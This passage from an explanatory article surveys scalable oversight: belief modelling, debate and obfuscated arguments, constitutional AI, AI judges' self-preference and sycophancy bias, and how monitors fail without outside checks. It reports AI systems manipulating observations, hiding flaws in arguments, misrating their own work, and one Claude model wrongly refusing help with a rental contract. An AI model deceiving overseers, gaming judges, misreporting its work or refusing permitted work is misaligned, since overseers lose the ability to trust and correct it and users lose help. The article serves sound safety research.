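Here *ξ* is what the AI did, *o* is what the person saw of it, and *ω* is a feature, such as "grasps the ball". *R<sub>ω</sub>* is how much the person values that feature. The two formulas differ only in that one uses *λ<sub>ω</sub>*, the extent to which the feature is present, and the other uses *ε<sub>ω</sub>*, the extent to which the person believes it is. The developers know the scores and the beliefs, and have to work out how much the person values each feature.

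Suppose an expert gives 3 points for a sound plan and 1 for a polished one, but the developers don't know this. Both plans below are polished and unsound.

| Plan | What the expert believes | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sound and polished | 4 |
| B | Polished but unsound | 1 |

A reward model trained only on plan A would learn that a polished, unsound plan deserves 4 points. If the developers also know the expert's beliefs, they can work out from plan A that soundness and polish together are worth 4 points, and from plan B that polish alone is worth 1. Soundness must therefore be worth 3. Because plan A is unsound, they can use the expert's own values to correct the mistaken score from 4 to 1.

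#### When the values can be recovered

Without plan B, the developers would know only that the two values add up to 4. Plan A could deserve 0, if polish is worth nothing, or 4, if polish is worth all 4 points. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, meaning the differences in worth that could exist without changing any of the person's feedback.

A belief model is called complete when it leaves no ambiguity that matters: any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also assign the same worth to everything the AI could do. If soundness and polish always went together in reality as well as in the expert's mind, the developers would never need to work out how much the expert values each one separately.

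One condition that guarantees completeness is that the person's beliefs "linearly cover" the combinations of features that can really occur. This means that developers can build each real combination by adding and subtracting combinations that the person has at some point believed were present. In the example, nobody showed the expert a sound but badly presented plan, but the developers can calculate its worth by subtracting the score for "polished" from the score for "sound and polished". This works even if the expert judges every plan incorrectly, as long as the expert's beliefs vary enough and the developers know what they were.

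Lang and Forré acknowledge that knowing a person's beliefs exactly is unrealistic, since nobody even has a full list of the features people care about. They therefore prove that a belief model can replace the true model if it is complete and "covers" that model. A covering model may use different features, as long as it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. A model covers the true one when a linear translation from its features to the person's also fits the person's beliefs about what they saw.

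Written comments would give developers some of the information they need. For example, an expert who praises a plan's comparison group must believe the plan has one. But people rarely write down everything they believe about a plan, and an unstated belief could still affect the score.

Developers can also use belief modelling to learn that the experts value soundness, but to score a plan nobody understands, they must still know whether the plan is sound. Lang and Forré treat the true features as part of the setting and say that a person may be unable to compute them, giving the correctness of an attempted proof as an example. Their preliminary proposal is to build covering models from the internal representations of large AI models. They point to sparse autoencoders, tools that convert a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. This requires a translation that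 looks much like the direct translator's job in the SmartVault. Belief modelling gives developers a good reason not to train on experts' mistakes, but they still need something close to an honest reporter to score the plan. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and includes no experiment showing that such a translation exists.

### Debate and the flaw that nobody can find

Debate is an attempt to bring out what an AI knows by giving a second AI a reason to reveal it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in a 2018 paper, *AI Safety via Debate*. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the basic set-up, in which a human judge must choose between two possible answers to a question. One AI argues for each answer, and training rewards whichever persuades the judge. If the first AI hides that someone has tampered with the camera, its opponent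 can win by pointing this out. The judge then only has to recognise the tampering once the opponent has shown where it is. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that AIs trained through debate learn to win by being honest. A reward model trained on the judges' verdicts would then summarise judgements made by people who knew the relevant facts.

Irving now thinks debate has a serious unsolved problem. He was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligent AI. In a June 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said researchers discovered the problem in experiments at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The researchers changed the rules whenever they found a way for the dishonest side to win, but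 eventually they found a winning strategy that they couldn't prevent.

The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but had a flaw somewhere, although neither debater knew where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater could say only that it probably contained a mistake, and the dishonest debater could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

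Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater can challenge one step, which the judge then checks. If neither debater knows which step is false, the honest debater has to guess and loses 99 times out of 100. Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily help, because a more capable dishonest debater can write an argument whose flaw is harder to find.

Irving thinks any method that relies on AI explanations, including amplification and constitutional AI, could run into the same problem once people can no longer reliably supervise AI. An AI may be much better at finding evidence for a claim than evidence that would defeat it. People who hear only the supporting evidence will reach the wrong conclusion, and a summary of their judgements will preserve it. Irving thinks there is a good chance this will happen. Present-day experiments can't settle the matter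 because, according to Irving, models can manage only a few rounds of argument before their accuracy decays, whereas people can debate for hours.

#### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 theoretical paper that Irving co-wrote, proposes different rules. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then has to show that the estimates are wrong, and the debate continues with a smaller claim until it reaches one simple enough for a person to judge.

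With the 100-step argument, the estimator can give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. It then expects one false step among the hundred, which shows that the argument as a whole is unreliable. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. A liar therefore no longer benefits when neither side can find the flaw, as it did under the old rules.

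The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but the proof assumes that the conclusion is stable, meaning that it doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An honest prover may have a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them essential. If the estimator gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being true, each estimate is only one point too low, but together they make the argument look doubtful. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, for instance one with several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may have no argument of that kind.

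The result also requires reliable human judgement at the end of the debate, and training that teaches the AIs to play well. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) list similar conditions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Debate would need a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and "exploration guarantees", meaning assurance that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones. They argue that, with all of these, debate would give AI systems the right training aim, though that is only part of making them safe.

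Irving evidently doesn't think the 2025 rules are enough, since he said in the interview a year later, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." The experts in the opening case could usefully test for stability even without a formal debate. A research plan that works only if all of its 100 assumptions hold deserves less trust than one that would still work if a few of them failed.

### Who vouches for the first assistant?

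Every method that uses AI to help people judge AI needs an assistant that people can trust. The post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers who say a system is safe because a safe assistant helped them check it must also explain how they know the assistant is safe. If they used an earlier assistant to check this one, they must explain how they know the earlier one is safe too.

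Leike and colleagues compared recursive reward modelling to proof by induction, which must establish a first case as well as the step from each case to the next. The post's author doesn't think anyone has yet built a safe assistant to serve as that first case. If the first assistant quietly favours plans that look good to people, every later assistant could agree with it, so their agreement wouldn't show that the plans are good. People can't establish that the first assistant is safe by asking it about itself or reading its own record of its work, because a misleading assistant could mislead them there too.

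The natural answer to this objection is to start with work that people can check themselves. For example, they can judge an assistant that finds quotations by whether the quotations are genuine and relevant. This makes the objection weaker against narrow assistants than against general ones. But the SmartVault argument still applies, because an assistant's good behaviour on work people can check doesn't show how it will behave on the rest.

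The post recommends avoiding the problem rather than trying to solve it. It says developers should concentrate on simpler tasks that people feel competent to judge, unaided or with conventional tools, and build broad agreement against more ambitious ones, such as an AI that runs a company. AI assistance could still add a second layer of safety if a system went into use only when unaided people and AI-assisted people both concluded that it was safe. Under this rule, a misleading assistant could block a safe system but couldn't get a dangerous one approved unless unaided people also mistakenly judged that system safe. The drawback is that developers would have to give up any plan that unaided people couldn't approve, including some very good ones.

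One commenter on the post argues that this restraint would fail when it mattered. In this view, the main danger comes from AI systems capable of running a company, whether or not anyone gives them the job. Once they exist, people will probably need trustworthy AIs that can do complicated work to help protect them. If developers refuse to work on overseeing complicated tasks, they will be left training ever more capable systems on observable results. That would teach the systems to manipulate what people observe, much as the SmartVault learns to manipulate the camera. The commenter would prefer that developers stop building such capable systems altogether. The post's author answers that the two kinds of restraint are compatible, and that a society concerned enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other.

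Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made a related objection to the companies' plans in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026. He argued that it is absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. He proposes building an AI that is an honest predictor first, then turning it into a capable agent. If this worked, it would provide a trusted first step. Critics doubt that it would be that sound in practice, or ready in time.

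### Trustworthy enough to help build the next

The best reply to the circularity objection is that the first assistant doesn't have to be perfect. If each system can notice and correct some of the faults in the next, later systems could be more trustworthy than earlier ones. Irving described this hope to 80,000 Hours as a "basin of attraction", in which a system that starts close enough to good behaviour would help supply training that brings its successors closer still.

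An invented rule shows how much the starting point could matter. Let *e* be the share of a system's important judgements that are bad, and suppose each system trains a successor with the share

$$e_{\text{next}} = 5e^2$$

If the first system gets 10 per cent wrong, its successors get 5 per cent, 1.25 per cent and then less than 0.1 per cent wrong. If the first system gets 30 per cent wrong, the second gets 45 per cent wrong and the third gets everything wrong. Errors shrink from one system to the next only if the first gets less than 20 per cent wrong, so a developer could start with an imperfect system as long as its error rate was reliably below that.

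Nobody knows where the boundary is for real systems, or whether there is one. Irving also describes a worse possibility, in which the training method has no good end state and harder training leads to bad behaviour from almost any starting point. Developers would need to know which situation they were in before they relied on the chain. For that they would need some estimate of how often the first system is wrong on work people can't check, and they can't get one from its record on work people can check.

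Some evidence supports the hopeful view. Irving says that traits tend to come in groups in language models, as they do in people. In research on "emergent misalignment", models trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. He says a recent OpenAI paper found that the effects of training on good behaviour also spread to other areas. If good traits come in groups, teaching a system honesty where people can check it could also make it honest elsewhere. According to Irving, Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, expected as early as 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew.

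Irving trusts this less, partly because of his own experience. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. He agrees that newer models generalise better but says they still make strange mistakes. For example, he recalls one of Anthropic's Claude models refusing to help with his rental contract because it misidentified the request as a possible cyberattack.

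His other example is the board game Go. A model trained to beat one weak opponent quickly learns tricks that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. This over-optimisation could also happen to a capable system trained on a weaker judge's verdicts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, is much more pessimistic than Irving. The two debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and holding a hand high or low to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

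Yudkowsky also co-wrote a fuller statement of the pessimistic case. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect that a superintelligent AI would very probably pursue its own goals and that these would be the wrong ones. They think that building one with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. They also doubt that AI will stay near human ability for long. In Go, AI took about a year to get from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

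A jump of that kind would be a serious problem for any chain of assistants, because the chain depends on small steps in ability and developers need time to find each system's faults. If AI passes through the human range in a year, developers may have time for only a few careful steps, with a large gap after each. Irving can't dismiss this concern, since he thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two or three years. But a rapid rise in ability doesn't by itself determine which goals a system ends up with. A system that was already trying to be honest might use its new abilities to be honest about more things.

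Irving and Yudkowsky agree more about what is known than about what is possible. Irving says that no current method is certain to work at scale, and that nobody can prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that scalable oversight would succeed. He wants Resolution to produce such proofs or show which methods fail. He also wants AI development to slow down immediately, partly because the methods that work may be several times slower than those that don't, and companies in a race wouldn't use the slower ones. Yudkowsky's remark was about institutions, so a proof alone wouldn't answer it. Companies and governments would also have to wait for the proof and then accept the slower method.

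## What happens when AI judgement replaces human judgement?

Developers can use AI judges before anyone has proved them reliable. AI judgements are cheaper and faster than human ones, which creates steady pressure to let AI do more of the judging. The three experts with a thousand research plans to judge each day could hand over the work to AI in four stages.

| Stage | What the experts do | What the AI does |
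|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | Judge every plan | Nothing |
| People judge a sample | Judge ten plans a day | Predicts their verdicts on the other 990 |
| People write principles | Write down what makes a plan good | Judges every plan by those principles |
| AI writes the standard too | State a broad aim | Writes the criteria and judges every plan by them |

Ordinary training on human feedback is already at the second stage, although it typically uses tens of thousands of human choices, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI*. At the third stage, people influence the scores only through the wording of the principles.

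Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) take the sequence further in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. A system can earn rewards for being confident, or for giving the same answer many times, without any standard learned from people. It can also invent its own tasks. At the top of their scale, which they describe as idealised, the tasks, the judge and the trained system all change together, while people set broad aims and safety limits and carry out independent checks. Each step introduces a new kind of error. For example, if a system makes the same mistake every time, rewarding agreement among its answers will reinforce the mistake.

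### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested the third stage on the part of a chatbot's training meant to make it harmless. They wrote 16 principles for the judge to follow. One was to choose the response that a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give.

Their method has two phases. In the first, a model that people have trained to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke harm, criticises its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and finally advised against the hacking. The researchers repeated the process four times per request and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful.

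In the second phase, the new model writes two answers to each request, and a language model judges which is better according to one of the principles. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these AI judgements about harm and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness, so people still supply about 43 per cent of the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

Crowd workers then compared the finished models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison was unfair to human feedback because the standard for a good answer had changed. In the earlier project that supplied the human judgements, crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Anthropic told crowd workers to prefer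 answers that explained the objection.

The experiment is weak evidence that AI judges harm better than people do, but it more strongly supports the claim that AI feedback makes a standard easier to change. Developers can rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of new judgements. Too much training made the model preachy, and it told people asking about racism or terrorism that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded the principles, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve. They admitted that they had chosen the principles ad hoc, and said a wider group should develop such principles in future.

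### A direct comparison with human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained some models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and others on the choices of a large language model that they had not trained for the job. The pairs and the training method were the same. The order of the answers tends to affect a judge's choice, so the researchers showed the AI each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human evaluators then graded the trained models.

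| Human verdict | Trained on human feedback | Trained on AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Answer more helpful than the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answer harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining both kinds of feedback worked no better than human feedback alone.

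The AI judge didn't have to be very accurate. On summaries, the largest judge agreed with people 78 per cent of the time and the smallest only 63 per cent. Yet people preferred the model trained with the smallest judge to the starting model 68 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 per cent with the largest. In another test, the starting model was also the judge, and it still became more helpful by learning from its own scores. This fits Leike and colleagues' assumption that judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

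The judge's 78 per cent is slightly above the 73 to 77 per cent rate at which people agreed with one another on the same dataset, but Lee and colleagues measured the judge only on pairs where people were confident of their choice, which are presumably easier. On chat answers, where they did not filter the pairs this way, the best figures were 69 per cent for helpfulness and 72 per cent for harmlessness.

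People graded the finished models in both Anthropic's and Google's experiments, so they had a good chance of noticing any serious damage from the AI's judgements. A developer who also automates the grading loses that protection. Lee and colleagues warned that training could amplify an AI judge's biases, and said that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

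### When AI writes the criteria

The experiment by Gaebler and colleagues on changing a model's priorities is close to the fourth stage. People at Anthropic wrote the constitution that the experiment started from, but Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into the 329 criteria, which the researchers refined over several rounds. The initial weights for the 89 criteria used in the experiments came from the models about to be trained. Each model scored a set of possible answers on every criterion and also ranked the answers. The researchers then calculated which weights best reproduced that model's rankings, without any person ranking the answers.

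The resulting weights unintentionally rewarded sycophancy. The researchers could see this because each criterion had its own weight. When they penalised sycophancy instead, the trained models' answers depended much less on users' stated opinions. In a separate test using preference data with a deliberate gender bias, conventional reward models largely copied the bias, while models restricted to the written criteria passed on much less of it. If the standard is readable and someone reads it, people can therefore still correct it even when AI does nearly all the judging.

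### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic has published the most detail about how this works in a current product. In January 2026, it released a new constitution for Claude, which it calls the final authority on how Claude should behave. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for its successors, including rankings of possible answers. Human judgement therefore enters mainly through the constitution itself, which Anthropic wrote with feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude.

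People also still judge individual answers. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, but its description of their work gives no numbers. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the text used in training, but that entry doesn't specify whether the preferences came from people or models. An outsider can't tell from these descriptions what share of the preferences people supply.

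People also play a smaller part in some of the testing. Anthropic assessed Opus 5's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons using only automated tests, without the expert testing and trials with human participants that it uses for some models. Its reason was that Opus 5 did not go beyond what the earlier Claude Mythos 5 could do. Automated tests can still be well grounded. One of these compared the model's predictions about genetic sequences with laboratory measurements, which are better evidence than anyone's opinion. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the "increasing automation of the evaluation process" for an earlier model, but his concern was that Claude was doing much of the evaluating.

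OpenAI's clearest account of the role people play in training is its 2025 explanation of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. That explanation doesn't give the weights of the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much users' ratings or any other human judgement counted. Google DeepMind's research on fact-checking doesn't describe how Google trains its commercial models.

Yang and colleagues report that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used explicit criteria both in producing training data and in reinforcement learning. They group this with methods whose standards ultimately come from people, but they don't say how often people checked the scores. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim their leading models have contributed to their own development, which could mean anything from writing code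 to deciding which answers a successor should learn from.

### Judges that favour their own kind

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that when AI replaces human raters, the main questions are how closely its choices match theirs and how its biases affect later training. An AI judge's bias towards its own writing is especially awkward because developers often use the same model, or closely related ones, for many parts of the work.

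This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answers for other reasons, either because they are better or because the question is too hard for it to tell good answers from bad. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as bias only how much more often a judge wrongly prefers its own inferior answers than similarly inferior answers from another model. Suppose a judge prefers its own bad answers to good ones 40 per cent of the time. If it makes the same mistake 35 per cent of the time with bad answers from an equally capable model, only 5 of the 40 percentage points are self-preference, and the other 35 are poor judging.

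Rubrics don't necessarily remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges were simply favouring text they found easy to predict. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 in programming, where 1 would mean no bias, but only 1.03 in medicine. The bias was stronger when the judge recognised an answer as its own, reaching 1.88 in programming.

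An AI judge's scores may depend more on perceived authorship than on who actually wrote the answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when nothing indicated whose selections they were. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author's name should therefore help, but it can't stop a judge from recognising its own style in a long research plan.

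#### Teachers that judge their students

An AI judge can still favour related models even if it never sees its own work. Suppose one model writes sample research plans, a smaller model learns from them, and the first model then judges the smaller model's plans. The smaller model has learned the first model's habits along with its skills, and the first model may reward both.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) tested for this effect and found it across several models and benchmarks. Judges favoured student models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model related to the judge by inheritance, or from another model in the same family. The paper concludes that this bias is harder to detect than previously known biases in AI judges. Research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) suggests that judges also favour models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another company may not be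 enough to avoid the bias.

Some improvements still appear when a different AI judge scores the work. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used judges from a single model family to improve an AI research agent's instructions. Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different family, then scored the results of 12 new tasks. Its scores showed an improvement of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. The sample is small, but it shows that related judges don't always produce a false gain.

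### When the same judge marks the training and the test

Using one AI judge throughout a project is convenient, but testing with that judge can't reveal its bias, because it makes the same mistake in the test as in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers now evaluate finished models and score answers against rubrics with the same set-up they built to get cheap AI preferences.

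AI judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). Suppose a judge gives every research plan the same score out of 100 as experts would, plus 5 points if it sounds confident. Some plans admit doubts, which the experts value. Removing those doubts lowers the experts' score by 2.5 points but earns the 5-point bonus, so the judge's score rises by 2.5. Training on the judge's scores continues until every plan sounds confident.

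| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that sound confident | 20% | 100% |
| Experts' average score | 60 | 58 |
| Judge's score on the training goals | 61 | 63 |
| Judge's score on new goals | 61 | 63 |

The developers sensibly tested the system on research goals it had not seen, which would have shown whether it had only memorised good plans for the training goals. The test couldn't show that the judge overrates confidence, because the judge also overrates it in plans for new goals. The developers might feel safer seeing scores rise on both sets of goals than on one, although the second score adds no information about this mistake.

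A different judge would help only if it were much less biased. If the second judge gave a bonus of 3 points, its average would rise from 60.6 to 61 and appear to confirm the improvement. Its average would fall only if the bonus were below 2.5 points, because removing the doubts makes a plan worse by that amount. Two judges from different companies could therefore both give higher scores to worse plans if both had been trained in ways that led them to favour confident prose.

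If the judge had added 5 points to every plan, confident or not, training would not have changed, because every comparison would have had the same result.

### Learning from AI-made data again and again

AI judgements can also be used to train the next model, whose judgements can then be used to train the one after it. Over successive models, rare opinions can disappear by chance, even if no model is biased. This is part of a problem researchers call model collapse.

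Suppose 1 per cent of expert comments on drug trials mention a rare blood disorder that makes a common drug dangerous. A model learns from 100 comments and then writes comments itself, mentioning the disorder exactly as often as its training data did. The next model learns from 100 of those, and so on. The chance that a set of 100 comments leaves out the disorder is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

There is therefore a 37 per cent chance of losing the concern in the first round. Once it has gone, no later model can learn it from these comments. If the process continues for long enough, 99 out of 100 such chains will lose the concern, and in the remaining one every comment will raise it. The average share of comments raising the concern across all the chains stays at 1 per cent, so a developer who looked only at averages would see no change.

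In this example, the developers can solve the problem by keeping the original comments. If every model learns from the original 100, one of which mentions the disorder, as well as 100 new ones, at least one comment in 200 will always mention it. But the old comments cover only what people noticed in old plans. Ye and Benton's experiments on over-optimisation suggest that the developers will still need fresh human feedback if the system begins writing a new kind of plan with a new kind of flaw.

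This calculation assumes that each model copies the frequencies in its data. A real model might have learned about the disorder from its general training and reintroduce it. But developers who filter AI-made data for quality may remove rare comments faster than chance would. NVIDIA's agreement filter, for example, dropped any reason that only one person had given.

The meaning of a standard can also change as one model passes it to another. Transformer compares this to the telephone game and imagines an instruction to check work carefully gradually becoming one to make the work look checked. This is a prediction, not an observed case. Speed matters because if each new generation of models takes months, a mistake can spread through several generations before researchers have properly studied the first.

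### When AI judges do better than hurried people

Human judgement also has problems, especially when people are tired or rushed. An AI judge can apply the same rule to the thousandth plan as to the first. A careful AI may well judge plans better than a rushed person who glances at each one.

To see when consistency helps, it is useful to separate random mistakes from a bias that affects every judgement in the same direction. If *b* is the bias, *s* is the typical size of the random mistakes and *n* is the number of independent judgements that developers average, the typical error is

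$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

Suppose hurried people have no bias but typically make random mistakes of 10 points, while an AI judge makes random mistakes of only 1 point but has a bias of 5 points.

| Judgements averaged | Typical error, people | Typical error, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 2 | 5.0 |

One AI judgement is much better than one person's and about as good as the average of four people's. The average of 25 people's judgements is clearly better than the AI's, and asking the AI 25 times hardly changes its error.

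Hurried people have biases too, such as approving whatever sounds right. In Anthropic's earlier project, crowd workers shared a preference for evasive answers, and the chatbot learned a habit of evasion that the company later wanted to remove. The fair comparison is between a particular AI judge and the human judging that a developer would actually pay for, and the AI can be the better of the two.

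Developers can easily show that an AI judge is consistent and mistake that for accuracy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied an AI judge to 2,160 attempts by AI agents at tasks in the tau2-bench benchmark. When the judge assessed the same attempt twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2 per cent of the attempts. In most of the disagreements, the judge passed attempts that the benchmark failed. The benchmark could be too strict in some cases, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong every time, but the results show that a judge can be extremely consistent while applying a different standard from the one developers thought they were using.

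AI judges do best when the question is narrow and the answer is in the text they are given. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on whether a cited source was relevant and whether it supported a claim. One of the cheapest models scored 0.908 on relevance, where 1 means no errors. But when the judges disagreed, no single model reliably matched the final label, and the paper concludes that people need to settle such cases. An AI could probably check more reliably than a tired expert whether each of the research plans names a comparison group. The experts' time would be better spent on questions such as whether that comparison group is the right one.

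### Worse work, hidden errors and lost control

In the example of the confident plans, the most obvious harm is that the plans got worse. This is also the easiest harm to measure, because experts could compare plans from before and after training. When Lee and colleagues had people compare summaries and chat answers in this way, AI feedback did no worse than human feedback. Quality did decline in the rubric experiments described earlier, but those involved long training against weak judges. So AI judgement doesn't always make the work worse, and it may improve work on familiar tasks.

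A more serious problem is that the developers in the example did not know that anything had gone wrong. Even if the work improves on average, that improvement can hide a growing number of dangerous plans. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't thoroughly tested or observed.

Developers can't count on the trained system to report such errors either. The publication Transformer cites a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so would lower their reward.

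Finally, nobody decided that confidence should be worth 5 points. An AI judge can introduce a rule like this without making the work any worse. Suppose it scores plans for large hospitals slightly higher than equally good plans for village clinics. Over time, the system stops proposing research for clinics. An expert would still approve any one of its plans, because each is sound. But the judge's scores have determined whose health matters, which people would have wanted to decide for themselves.

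Human-written principles reduce this danger without removing it. Gaebler and colleagues point out that even detailed principles leave much open about how to balance competing considerations, and an AI judge has to fill those gaps. Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution at any time, and because the text is public, outsiders can argue for changes. But if Claude's rankings reflect a preference that the constitution doesn't mention, people can't correct it until they find it, and by then the next model may have learned it too.

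## How can one check that a summary still reflects human judgement?

To find out whether a feedback summary still reflects human judgement, developers have to ask people. A system can keep complete records of its plans, scores and reasons, and software can search those records for anything unusual, but the records don't include what the experts would think of the plans today.

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a general argument of this kind about AI systems that pursue a goal people have set. If a system keeps to its goal in one run and departs from it in another, but both runs leave exactly the same record, a monitor that reads only the record will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Adding monitors doesn't help if they all read only that record. Only information from outside the record can separate the two cases, and Li and colleagues use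 the term "anchor" for the point where that information enters.

For example, a bibliography entry with authors, a title, a journal and a year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a checker has to search the literature to find out. One audit found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist.

A feedback summary can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an AI judge gives a plan 80 points, mainly for naming a comparison group. The experts may still agree with that score, or they may have learned from recent trials that another safeguard matters more and would now give the plan 50. The plan, the score and the judge's reasons are the same in both cases, so nine more AI judges reading them couldn't tell which case is true.

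The proof is hard to dispute, but it applies only where two such runs are possible, which developers have to establish for each system. Sometimes the record is enough to answer the question. For example, a program can check whether code compiles, and people then only have to approve the specification. The proof also leaves room for useful evidence, even where it rules out certainty. A monitor may catch most problems, as long as somebody has tested it against reliable labels.

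### How often to check

Li and colleagues also calculate how many steps of a task a system can take between outside checks. If each step is correct with a probability of at least *p*, given that all the earlier ones were, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with a probability of at least *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. Developers choose a target *τ* for that probability. The longest stretch that meets it is

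$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With *p* at 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the fraction is about 13.5, so the system can take 13 steps.

| Chance that each step is correct | Target | Steps between checks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 13 |
| 95% | 90% | 2 |
| 99% | 50% | 68 |
| 99% | 90% | 10 |

A target of 50 per cent is lax, since it allows an even chance that something has gone wrong by the next check.

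The formula is for steps in a task, such as a coding agent's cycles of editing and testing. To apply it to a feedback summary, developers would have to treat each update, such as a rewritten rubric or a retrained reward model, as a step. They would also have to assume that the summary started out faithful, that each update either keeps it faithful or doesn't (although faithfulness is a matter of degree), and that late updates are as reliable as early ones. The last assumption is doubtful because training leads models to exploit a summary's mistakes, so a rubric that worked last month can fail on this month's plans even if nobody has changed it.

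Developers would also need to know *p*. After ten successful updates in a row, they can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is at least 0.74, because 0.74 to the power of 10 is about 0.05. Even with the lax target, that allows only two updates between checks, so a team with a short record should check after almost every update.

A check only helps if people find the errors and correct them. Li and colleagues give an example with 100 steps, a check after every 13 steps and a 99 per cent chance of correcting any error. They calculate at most a 3.8 per cent chance that some check leaves an error in place, but warn that developers have to measure the actual correction rate.

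### Keeping reference labels independent

Reference labels are fresh human judgements, made independently of the AI judge and reserved for testing it. Netflix and Meta have described how they collect and renew these labels.

At Netflix, AI judges decide whether short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series are good enough to show. In the company's experiments, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, had people rate a sample of about 300 each week. At least three people rated each one, and the majority's verdict became the reference label. The researchers then measured how well the judge and each rater matched these labels. They would get an alert if the judge fell more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure.

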